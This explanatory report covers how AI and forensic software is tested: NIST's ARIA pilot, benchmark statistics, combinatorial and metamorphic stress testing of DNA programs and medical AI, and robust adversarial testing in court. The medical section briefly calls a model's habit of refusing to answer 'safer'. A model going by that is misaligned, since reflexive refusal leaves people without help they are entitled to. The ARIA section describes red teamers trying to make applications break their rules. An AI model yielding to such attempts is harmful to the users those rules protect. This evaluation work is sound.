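NIST has tried out a combination of methods itself in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which it launched in May 2024. Developers submitted applications based on generative AI, and NIST tested them at three levels. In model testing, testers send the application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they might in ordinary life and then fill in a questionnaire.

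The pilot used three harmless tasks to represent more serious risks (NIST, 2025). In one, the application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In another, it planned meals around a person's dietary needs, which represented the risks of personalised advice, such as harmful bias. In the third, it planned travel, which represented the risk of stating falsehoods confidently. The instructions suggested, for example, that red teamers might get the application to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

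An application could break the rules by releasing something prohibited or by withholding something permitted. Counting both is sensible because a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would otherwise get a perfect score for avoiding spoilers.

NIST combined the judgements of expert annotators with the testers' own impressions into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. The report gives three examples:

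| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

For red teaming and field testing, each score is the average of a score from the annotators and a score from the testers. In application B's field tests, for example, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the testers' was 5.00, for an average of 4.29. The overall score in each row is the worst of the scores for the three levels. This rule is cautious because a good result at one level can't cancel out a bad one at another.

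NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task, but each application's scores can be compared across its row. Applications A and B looked safer with the fixed prompts than in any other test, while application C looked far riskier with them. If the field tests are closest to real use, a buyer who saw only the fixed-prompt scores would have underestimated the risk of A and B and probably overestimated the risk of C.

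The fixed prompts were few and rather narrow, which may explain part of this. NIST lists eight for meal planning, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone who wants the food "the more raw, the better". The television task had only three prompts. NIST also had not yet worked out how to calculate a margin of error for these scores, so small differences such as 2.36 against 2.88 may mean nothing.

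Even the experts found it hard to say when an application had broken a rule. In one set of judgements, annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. A second set, which NIST calls calibrated, has 49 yes answers and 218 no answers. Leaving out the uncertain answers, annotators found violations 29 percent of the time in the first set and 18 percent in the second. Calibration normally means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way. If that explains the gap, how annotators read the question affected the results about as much as many differences between products would. The two sets may also cover different conversations. Ordinary users should not expect either rate, since people in some of the conversations were trying to cause violations.

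ARIA is stronger on independence than NIST's written guidance, because the developers gave NIST access to their applications and NIST ran the tests. A sceptic could still object that, in the pilot, the testers decided which questions counted towards which property only after the testing was over. Anyone who decides this after seeing the results can unintentionally choose the questions that give a tidy answer. NIST says it could decide this at the design stage in future, which would be an easy improvement.

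It is also unclear how much the stand-ins reveal about the real risks. A developer is likely to work much harder to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon than to stop it from giving away the ending of *Friends*. An application that leaks spoilers may therefore be quite good at withholding dangerous information, or the reverse.

### Automated benchmarks for language models

Fixed prompts remain popular because they take little time and labour to use. In an automated benchmark, software gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers, so a tester can compare dozens of models overnight. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft on such benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government technology, reports that the centre took comments until 31 March and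 that the draft covers how to design benchmarks and report results.

Reporting deserves the attention, because a bare score can easily mislead. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error of a score p on n questions is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the first model's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the second model's is slightly less. If each model answered its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points. This is larger than the 4-point gap between the scores, so the gap gives a buyer little reason to prefer the second model. When both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question, which usually gives a more precise result. NIST's 2025 outline would have evaluators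 report how accurate, uncertain and generalisable their findings are, which would help buyers avoid choosing a model on such weak evidence.

A larger sample will not help if the answers were in the model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include published benchmarks, a problem testers call contamination. NIST's face recognition tests avoid it because the developers never see the photographs, and the new AI Technology Evaluation should avoid it too by using exclusive data. But outsiders cannot inspect the questions either, so they have to trust NIST to have written good ones.

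### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The centre that wrote the benchmark draft also tests companies' models. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In the autumn of 2026 the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

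*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a difficult year at the centre. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

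The centre still publishes advice on testing methods. In late November it released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence and "uplift" normally means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Companies can therefore read how the government thinks they should test a model, but the results of the government's own tests aren't public.

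Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that centre staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. IEEE's three kinds of independence don't really cover this situation, since the centre is separate from a company such as OpenAI in all three. But a tester can also come under pressure from its own government, and publishing its findings is one of the few protections against that.

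The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

### Flexibility against accountability

Industry has mostly welcomed NIST's decision not to prescribe tests. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, praised the outline as a constructive approach, as did the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025). The manufacturer Schneider Electric went further, arguing that letting developers and users of AI "self-assess risk for their unique use cases" gives them the flexibility to manage it properly (quoted on a slide in Schlenoff, *Keynote for ANSI Innovation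 Summit*).

These companies would bear the cost of mandatory tests, but their argument is good. A test that suits a DNA program is useless for a chatbot that advises on benefits, and a fixed 2023 list of tests for language models would be nearly worthless now. Marks, who has spent much of his career assessing technology risks, adds that fixed lists encourage box-ticking. In his experience, an organisation can become very good at proving that it completed an assessment without assessing the right risk. He would rather managers asked why the testers chose these measurements and what they did not test.

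An organisation that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones. A DNA laboratory that tested only clean two-person mixtures could truthfully report that it had met its objectives. The questions Marks suggests would expose this, but only if someone who would be unhappy with the answer asks them. A manager who has already paid for the software may not mind, and a defendant may never see the report.

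Taylor (2026), who helped to set up the centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that powerful systems should face consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. He warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

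A common test lets buyers compare products and makes it harder for developers to choose tests that favor their own. But Taylor's proposal is vulnerable to Goodhart's law and contamination, since developers can train for a public benchmark. It would also do little for the laboratory with faint four-person mixtures, because the laboratory's samples differ from everyone else's. Common tests are probably better suited to general dangers, such as whether a model will help someone write malicious software, than to local uses.

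A standard can leave the choice of tests open and still be strict about who runs them and what they disclose. It could require an outside assessor for high-stakes systems, a written plan before testing begins, and publication of the results and of any tests the organisation considered but dropped. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) partly supports this approach. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods but also asked it to emphasise diverse evaluation teams, participation by several kinds of stakeholder, and community reporting.

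NIST's 2025 outline would require evaluators to explain what they could not measure and why they put one objective ahead of another. An outsider could use that explanation to spot a test chosen because it was easy, but the outline does not require evaluators to share it with outsiders.

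## How is a stress test built?

The techniques below change the test conditions systematically, so that a wrong answer also helps the tester find its cause. A tester who runs a program on random difficult samples will probably find some failures, but may not learn what caused them. None of these techniques requires the source code.

### Sweeping one condition

In a sweep, the tester worsens one condition step by step while holding everything else fixed, and records where errors begin. To test face recognition, the tester might darken the same video a little at a time. To test gunshot detection, the tester might play increasingly loud street noise behind the same shots.

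Suppose a crime laboratory is testing a program that compares DNA mixtures with individual people's profiles. It mixes DNA from three volunteers in fixed proportions and halves the total amount at each step, from 1,000 picograms (trillionths of a gram) down to about 31. It makes 20 mixtures at each step and has the program compare each one with its three contributors. If the program wrongly excludes no contributors down to 250 picograms, but does so in two of 60 comparisons at 125 and nine at 62, the laboratory has a good reason to set the program's lower limit somewhere above 125. It should also compare the same mixtures with non-contributors, because the program may start wrongly including people at a different amount.

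Testers can also vary one setting across a range of values. In the Hillary case, running STRmix at peak thresholds of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 units could have shown where its result changed, and perhaps which peak caused the change.

A sweep covers only one path through the possible conditions, so the laboratory's three-person series would reveal little about four-person mixtures. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, give the example of a lane-detection model that works in fog or motion blur alone but fails when both are present.

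### Faults that need several conditions at once

The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who varies the pressure but keeps the volume at 200 will never see the failure.

NIST began studying in 1999 how many such conditions real failures need. The guide gives these cumulative percentages for five kinds of software:

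| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and NIST reports that it has never seen one that needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues call this pattern the interaction rule. They warn that testing every pair of conditions may still miss 10 to 40 percent of faults or more, which is too many for critical software.

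The rule is based only on failures that somebody has found, and failures with many causes are the hardest to find. Kuhn and colleagues call the data inconclusive. They also suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the remaining ones involve more conditions. If so, testing pairs may be least adequate for a mature program such as STRmix, which laboratories have run for years.

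### Covering every pair with a few tests

The interaction rule matters because one test can try many pairs at once. A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of any two settings appears at least once (or any three, or more, if the tester wants stronger coverage). NIST gives an array for four factors with two values each. Applied to DNA mixtures, it could look like this:

| Test | Contributors | Amount of DNA | Condition | Contributors related? |
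|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | Ample | Intact | No |
| 2 | Two | Faint | Degraded | Yes |
| 3 | Four | Ample | Degraded | Yes |
| 4 | Four | Faint | Intact | Yes |
| 5 | Four | Faint | Degraded | No |

These five tests cover only five of the 16 possible combinations, but they include every possible pair of conditions. For example, faint and ample DNA are each tested in both intact and degraded samples. No test combines four contributors, faint DNA, degradation and family ties, so a fault that occurs only when all four are present would go undetected.

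The savings grow quickly with more factors. Suppose a tester picks ten factors and gives each one three values:

- number of contributors
- total DNA
- proportions of the mixture
- degradation
- shared alleles
- typing kit
- number of copying cycles
- peak threshold
- correction for shared ancestry
- the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors (one too low, correct, or one too high)

Testing every combination of ten factors with three settings each would take 3^10, or 59,049, tests. Far fewer tests can cover every combination of settings for each pair of factors. There are 45 pairs with nine combinations each, or 405 in total. Each test covers 45 of these, so nine tests would be enough if none overlapped. Some overlap is unavoidable, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives the smallest possible number of tests as 14.

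For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t factors grows roughly in proportion to:

v^t log n

Adding factors therefore adds few tests, while adding values or covering larger combinations adds many. Even so, Kuhn and colleagues use 13 tests to cover every combination of values for any three of ten on/off settings, while testing all possible combinations of the ten would take 1,024. NIST's free tool, ACTS, generates arrays that cover combinations of up to six factors and can leave out impossible combinations.

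When a test fails, the tester can list its 45 pairs and cross off those that also appeared in a passing test. If a pair caused the failure, it is among those left, and a few more tests can usually identify it.

An array can only cover the factors and values that somebody chose. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that the method's success on machine learning depends mainly on this choice. If the tester leaves out family ties, the program may pass all 14 tests and still fail on brothers. The same can happen if "low" DNA means 200 picograms in the test and 20 in casework. An independent tester should therefore ask defence experts as well as the laboratory which factors to include.

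### Repeated runs when the answers vary

Covering arrays were designed for software in which a bad combination of inputs causes a failure every time, so one run of each test is enough. In DNA mixture analysis, face recognition and language models, a bad combination may only make an error more likely. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes machine learning as having non-deterministic faults, which even exhaustive testing may not reproduce.

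If a combination causes an error with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one error in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same calculation is used for false matches in a database search.

If a system makes an error one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once requires 29 runs, so the 14 tests require 406 runs. The tester should then report an error rate for each test instead of a pass or a fail. Even 29 runs without an error only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 10 percent.

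The results of a stress test also depend on what the tester repeats. Running a DNA program 29 times on one chart measures only the program's own randomness. The laboratory has to copy a tiny sample afresh each time to include the chance effects of copying. A face recognition program may always give the same answer for the same photograph, so the tester needs many different dark photographs.

Arif and colleagues use error rates to check whether changes to a model's input interact. If a model gets 90 percent of images right under one change and 80 percent under another, it should get about 72 percent right under both, provided the changes act independently. A result far below that would suggest that the changes make each other worse. Their software tests changes singly and in pairs, then predicts the results for three or four at once. In experiments on five image and language tasks, this needed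 60 to 80 percent less computation, and the error in its estimate of overall robustness was under 7 percent. The method is useful for estimating an average, but stress tests are often meant to find the one disastrous combination, which an accurate average can hide.

### Checking answers when nobody knows the right one

Kuhn and colleagues point out that a thousand test inputs are little help if nobody knows what the program should produce for each. People who test DNA analysis software have this problem because likelihood ratios have no single true value.

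Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing a program's answers with each other. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Suppose a DNA program gives a ratio of 40,000 for a mixture. Nobody can say whether that is right, but listing the loci in reverse order should not change it, and swapping the two hypotheses should turn it into 1/40,000. If the program treats the loci separately, as New York's FST did, deleting a locus with a ratio of 4 should reduce the overall ratio to 10,000.

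A test like this could have exposed FST's undisclosed function without the source code. A tester with a working copy could have raised the listed frequency of one of the sample's alleles in small steps, while lowering that of an allele absent from the sample. The ratio should change smoothly, but when the frequencies of the sample's alleles added up to 97 percent, FST would have dropped the locus. If that locus had a ratio of 3.13, as one did in the "pen B" sample, the overall ratio would suddenly have fallen by about two-thirds.

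Applying this to medical advice takes more judgement. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians. They presented each case under 16 sets of conditions, which gave 960 responses. According to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was.

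In some versions, a relative or friend played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this shifted the tool's recommendation, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (1 would mean no effect). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is clear, though its size is uncertain. Ramaswamy and colleagues see this as a bias, but a doctor might reasonably give a relative's account some weight. The expected result is therefore less certain than when a tester reverses a list of loci.

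Changes that should have no effect on a program's answer can also mislead if the tester takes them too far. Slightly blurring a photograph shouldn't change whose face the program identifies, but heavy blurring may leave nothing to recognise. A program that always gives the same answer would pass every test of this kind, so the tester also needs to include changes that should alter the answer.

### Putting the operator inside the test

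People choose many of the inputs to these systems and decide what to do with the outputs. If testers always give a DNA program the correct number of contributors, they measure its performance under conditions that analysts cannot guarantee. A wrong estimate of that number caused the false exclusions in the STRmix exercise described earlier, yet some laboratories have left the analyst out of their tests.

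A better procedure is to slip known samples into ordinary casework, let several analysts make all the usual decisions, and then rerun the program with the correct number of contributors. If the analysts' runs produce eight false exclusions and the corrected runs produce two, six of the errors came from wrong estimates of the number of contributors. Better training might prevent those six, but the other two have a different cause.

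Operators also catch errors. For example, a person reading the chart could have caught EuroForMix's false exclusion. A test without the operator can therefore make a system look worse than it is, as well as better.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used cases written by clinicians, but a frightened patient may forget to mention the most important symptom or ignore good advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the "litmus test" for such tools will be how they perform in real triage.

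### NIST's minimum for developers

NIST also recommends 11 basic checks for any software developer in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021). The guidelines are voluntary and were written after a presidential order on cybersecurity gave the agency 60 days to recommend minimum standards. Developers should think through likely attacks, automate their tests, scan the code for common bugs and for passwords left in it, and turn on the protections built into their programming tools. They should also run black-box tests, tests based on the structure of the code, tests for past bugs, and fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. The last two checks are to scan any web interface and to check code borrowed from elsewhere.

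Black and colleagues list combinatorial testing as one source of test cases, but use "stress testing" more narrowly, to mean overloading a system. They don't cover specialised testing of machine learning and safety-critical systems, or the procedures people follow when they use the software. A DNA vendor could therefore follow all 11 recommendations without measuring a false inclusion rate. Fuzzing mostly finds crashes, so it can miss false inclusions that a program produces without crashing.

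The advice on past bugs is probably the most useful to outsiders. If STRmix's developers published a test for each of the 14 faults they have acknowledged, any laboratory could check whether any of those faults had returned in a new version.

Tests based on the structure of the code are much less useful for neural networks than for conventional software. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) notes that life-critical aviation software must pass tests that exercise the conditions in its code. But a single photograph may run nearly all of a neural network's code and reveal almost nothing about how it handles rare inputs. NIST and Virginia Tech are instead developing ways to measure how much of the range of real-world conditions a set of tests covers, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*.

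### A stress test of medical AI

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research combined a sweep with several metamorphic tests to find out whether AI models that scored well on medical exam questions were using the accompanying images, such as X-rays and photographs of skin. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

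In the first test, researchers removed the images from *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent. They then picked 175 of these questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would give 20 percent, but GPT-5 scored 37.7 percent without the images. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent because it usually refused to answer, which is safer, although an ordinary benchmark would count it as a failure.

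To find out how GPT-5 was guessing, the team replaced the wrong options one at a time with irrelevant ones from other questions. The right answer stayed on the list throughout. GPT-5's scores, in percent, were:

| Wrong options replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 37.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 20.0 |
| With the image | 66.3 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 90.9 |

Irrelevant options made the questions easier when the model had the image, but without the image its score fell steadily to chance, so the original wrong options must have been helping it guess. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned associations between questions and options. Exam writers also tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which may reveal the right answer. In either case, part of the original score did not come from reading the images.

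The evidence from shuffling the answer options is weaker. Without images, GPT-5's correct answers fell from 66 to 56 after the shuffle, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on the options' positions. With images, they rose from 116 to 124, which Gu and colleagues think may be chance. If chance can add eight correct answers, it could also explain much of a loss of ten. Testing several different orders would have helped to show whether the loss was due to chance.

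In another test, the team changed the correct answer to 40 questions by replacing each image with one that matched a previously wrong option. GPT-5 scored 83.3 percent with the original images and 51.7 percent with the new ones. It followed the new images far more often than chance, but much less reliably than its original score would suggest. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

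### Why a stress test does not give the ordinary error rate

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. Most people who ask a health question are not having an emergency, so this figure doesn't measure how many users get dangerous advice. It also depends on which emergencies are tested. The tool correctly handled classic ones such as stroke, so a test with more strokes would have produced a lower figure.

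An overall error rate is the average of the rates for each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives figures that show how much the weights matter. In 150 responses to questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency seven times, or 4.7 percent. Four of these errors were among the 50 high-risk cases (8 percent) and three among the other 100 (3 percent). If only one user in 50 were high-risk, the same rates would give an overall figure of 3.1 percent. On an emergency line where four callers in five were high-risk, it would be 7 percent. (Four errors in 50 is also a small number, and the true rate for high-risk cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent.)

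Covering arrays distort the mix of cases even more, because they include every pair of conditions, however rare. In the ten-factor example, about a third of the tests would use badly degraded DNA, though a laboratory might see it in one case out of 50. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which pass rates from such test sets did not reproduce the developer's quality figure for an object detector. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, a tester has to find out how often each condition occurs there and weight the results to match. A defendant whose case rests on a faint four-person mixture needs the error rate for similar samples, which the weighted average would not provide.

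## How can a test reflect the conditions of a particular case?

A program's overall accuracy can hide how it performs in a particular case. Abebe and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical DNA program that is always right about 99 percent of mixtures and always wrong about the rest. An expert could correctly tell the jury that the program is 99 percent accurate, but a defendant whose sample belongs to the 1 percent would get a wrong answer however many times the program was run.

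A program's errors cluster in certain kinds of samples, though the divisions aren't perfectly neat. A DNA program may do well on two-person mixtures and badly on five-person ones, and a gunshot detector that works on a quiet street may fail next to a building site. A validation study supports a claim about a whole population of samples, but a trial usually depends on the result for one sample.

### Benchmark evaluation and local validation

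Benchmark evaluations, such as NIST's face recognition tests, test a system under generic conditions meant to resemble many uses. Local validation tests it under the conditions of one particular use. For example, a police force could film volunteers at night with its own street cameras and have its own detectives search for them.

Benchmarks are large and let buyers compare products. Local tests are usually small, and their results may be useless to another town, but they include the cameras, thresholds and staff that will produce errors in actual use.

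A crime laboratory's internal validation reflects the laboratory's own conditions but not those of a particular case, because its scientists choose the test samples before they know what evidence the police will bring them. Abebe and colleagues point out that a fully independent tester has the same difficulty. An independent tester lacks one motive for choosing easy samples, but still can't ensure that the samples resemble a swab taken three years later.

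### Valid in general and valid as applied

In 2016 PCAST, the US president's science advisory council, distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it gives repeatable and accurate results, with a measured error rate, for a stated kind of sample. It has validity as applied if the people in a particular case were capable of using it properly and did so. If an analyst miscounts the contributors to a DNA mixture, even an excellent program can give a result that is not valid as applied.

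For complex DNA mixtures, the council considered validity proven only for up to three contributors, with at least 20 percent of the DNA from the person of interest. It expected these limits to widen as laboratories published more evidence. The federal ruling in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz* cites both points. It also cites a 2017 addendum in which the council advised judges to check whether published studies cover the sample in front of them, including the quantity and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the share from the person of interest.

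The share matters because it can amount to the DNA of very few cells. A human cell holds between six and seven picograms of DNA, so 20 percent of a 200-picogram sample is about six cells' worth. Seven percent is about two cells' worth, and with so little DNA, chance strongly affects which alleles appear in the chart.

STRmix's developers responded with a study that pooled validation data from 31 laboratories. According to the *Ortiz* ruling, the study validated the program for mixtures of up to five people, as long as the person of interest had contributed at least 20 percent of the DNA and there was enough DNA overall. The US Department of Justice said it would not adopt the council's recommendations on the admissibility of forensic evidence. Judges have not treated the 20 percent limit as binding either. In one Michigan case, a trial judge excluded a STRmix result for a man who had supposedly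 contributed about 7 percent of a mixture, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2021. According to Midpage's *United States v. Daniel Gissantaner*, the appeals court left any remaining concerns to cross-examination.

A judge can easily apply a fixed limit without a statistician, but the limit is crude. A program does not suddenly become unreliable when a person's share drops from 20 percent to 19, and the limit does not show how quickly errors increase below it.

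### Robust adversarial testing

Abebe and colleagues propose a more flexible procedure, which they call robust adversarial testing. It combines the defence's job of looking for flaws in the prosecution's evidence with machine learning research on how well systems perform when conditions change.

In their notation, A is the tool. Q is a distribution of test cases, meaning a population of possible inputs and how common each one is. The function check(A, Q) returns Pass if the tool performs acceptably on that population and Fail if it doesn't. F is a family of such distributions, each of which resembles the case in some way. The rule is:

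A passes if check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

The tool must therefore pass on the worst distribution in the family. Suppose the acceptable rate of false inclusions is 1 percent, and a DNA program has rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.8 percent on three distributions. Its average rate of 0.7 percent would pass, but the program fails this test because its rate on the third distribution is above 1 percent.

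A sample might appear to contain 100 to 200 picograms of DNA from two people, with two to four times as much from one as from the other. The defence would first assemble what Abebe and colleagues call the data universe. Ideally, this would contain every possible sample, with every software setting and the correct answer for each. In practice, it consists of whatever data existing validation studies provide, such as PROVEDIt, a public database with several hundred mixtures of DNA from two to four people.

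The defence then picks features of the case and finds the tests that match them. Abebe and colleagues give three distributions for this example:

- two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA
- two-person mixtures that a laboratory analysed on equipment from the same manufacturer as in the case
- two-person mixtures with a contributor ratio between 2:1 and 4:1

The last step is to choose the check. In a DNA case, the defence might require evidence that the program falsely includes fewer than 1 percent of non-contributors. It then runs the program on all three sets of samples, or uses existing results if they are detailed enough.

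Each distribution in the list matches the number of contributors and one other feature. A program could pass on all three and still fail on samples that combine little DNA with an uneven ratio, much as the lane-detection model failed only when fog and blur occurred together. Abebe and colleagues therefore allow the defence to match several features at once. But the number of combinations grows quickly, since 20 features give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

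Testing so many distributions makes a good program more likely to fail at least one check by chance. If the program has a 5 percent chance of failing each check this way, and the checks are independent, it has a 14 percent chance of failing at least one of three and a 64 percent chance of failing at least one of 20. Overlapping sets of samples would reduce this problem but not remove it. The defence should either keep the family small or adjust each check for the number of checks.

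The same procedure works for other tools. If prosecutors used software to identify someone in footage of a crime at night, the defence could test it on night-time video. The procedure works less well when nobody agrees on what a correct answer would be. Abebe and colleagues give the example of a score for "latent criminality" based on photographs of faces, which has no accepted measure of performance. They would treat the lack of a measure as a reason to contest the score.

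### Who chooses the tests

Under this proposal, the defence chooses both the family of distributions and the pass mark. Abebe and colleagues compare defence lawyers with security researchers whom a company invites to break into its computers. They argue that a neutral body such as NIST is valuable for general evaluation but less suited to looking for the weaknesses that matter to one defendant.

A defence team could abuse this power by filling the family with samples that the program is known to fail on. The main safeguard is the rule that evidence must be relevant. If the case involves a clean two-person mixture, the prosecution can ask the judge to exclude results from tests on degraded five-person mixtures. The pass mark is harder to control. Abebe and colleagues want researchers to publish guidelines that reflect what their field currently accepts. For example, a program that reads handwritten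 digits with 80 percent accuracy would no longer be acceptable because others do far better.

The framework does not settle what happens when the prosecution disputes the defence's choices. A judge would have to decide, probably after hearing from two experts. Requiring the defence to write down its distributions and pass mark before seeing any results would help stop it from searching the data for a failure and building the family around it. The prosecution could propose its own family on the same terms.

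If a distribution has too few samples to estimate the program's performance with confidence, the program fails the check, even if nobody has shown that it made a mistake. The reasoning is that the prosecution is relying on the program and so ought to show that it works on samples of this kind. If missing data counted as a pass, a developer could protect its product by never testing it on difficult samples.

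Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would rule out all statistical software if the family had too many distributions, or very narrow ones. If the court applied the same rule to evidence that helps the defence, it could also hurt an innocent defendant whom the program excludes.

### Relevance against sample size

The more closely a tester matches the case, the fewer tests remain. Consider an invented database of 2,000 independent tests, each of which compares a different mixture with someone who did not contribute to it. The program made no false inclusions in any of them. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest error rate that the results leave reasonably plausible:

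p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests that match the case on | Number of tests | False inclusions | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Number of contributors | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Number of contributors and amount of DNA | 40 | 0 | 7.2% |
| Number of contributors, amount of DNA and ratio | 12 | 0 | 22% |

The program made no errors in any row. A prosecutor could cite the top row to argue that the error rate is almost certainly below 0.15 percent, while defence counsel could cite the bottom row to argue that nobody has ruled out an error rate of one in five. Both calculations would be correct, but the prosecutor's figure is for a typical sample in the database, and the defendant's sample may not be typical.

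With only 12 tests, the bound in the bottom row mostly reflects a lack of information. It isn't evidence that the program gets a fifth of such cases wrong. A single false inclusion would raise the bound to about 34 percent.

If the pass mark is an error rate below 1 percent, the program needs 299 tests without an error. It would barely pass on the row with 300 tests and fail on the rows with 40 and 12. If the pass mark were below 0.1 percent, it would need 2,995 tests without an error.

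A laboratory might try to enlarge its test by comparing each of its 12 mixtures with 200 non-contributors, for a total of 2,400 comparisons. These aren't independent, because all 200 comparisons for a mixture use the same chart. If the analyst misread that chart, the mistake can affect all of them. The extra comparisons show how often a non-contributor resembles one of these mixtures by chance, but they reveal little about how the program would handle a new mixture.

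### The reference class problem

The table does not show which row the jury should hear about. Lawyers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any sample belongs to many classes, such as all two-person mixtures, all swabs from gun grips, or all samples that a particular analyst processed on a Tuesday. Each class may have a different error rate, and nothing in the sample determines which class to use.

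A test cannot match a case on every factor. The NIST review lists more than 20 factors that affect DNA results. Even if each had only two possible values, 20 factors would give more than a million kinds of sample, so almost every case would be the only one of its kind.

Abebe and colleagues cite two responses from legal scholars. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that the difficulty of choosing a class limits the value of statistical models in court. Edward Cheng is more optimistic and suggests using statisticians' methods for choosing between models. Roughly, a tester would match on a feature only if it improves predictions enough to make up for the data lost by matching. The tester would probably match on the amount of DNA but not on the day of the week.

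Abebe and colleagues also say that their problem is somewhat different, because they are testing a finished model while scholars of the reference class are concerned with building one. That is true, but a tester who picks samples still has to decide which ones are similar enough. Requiring a pass on several classes makes the choice less arbitrary, since no single class decides the outcome. An expert could also show the judge all four rows of the table and explain why the bound grows.

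### Borrowing from nearby conditions

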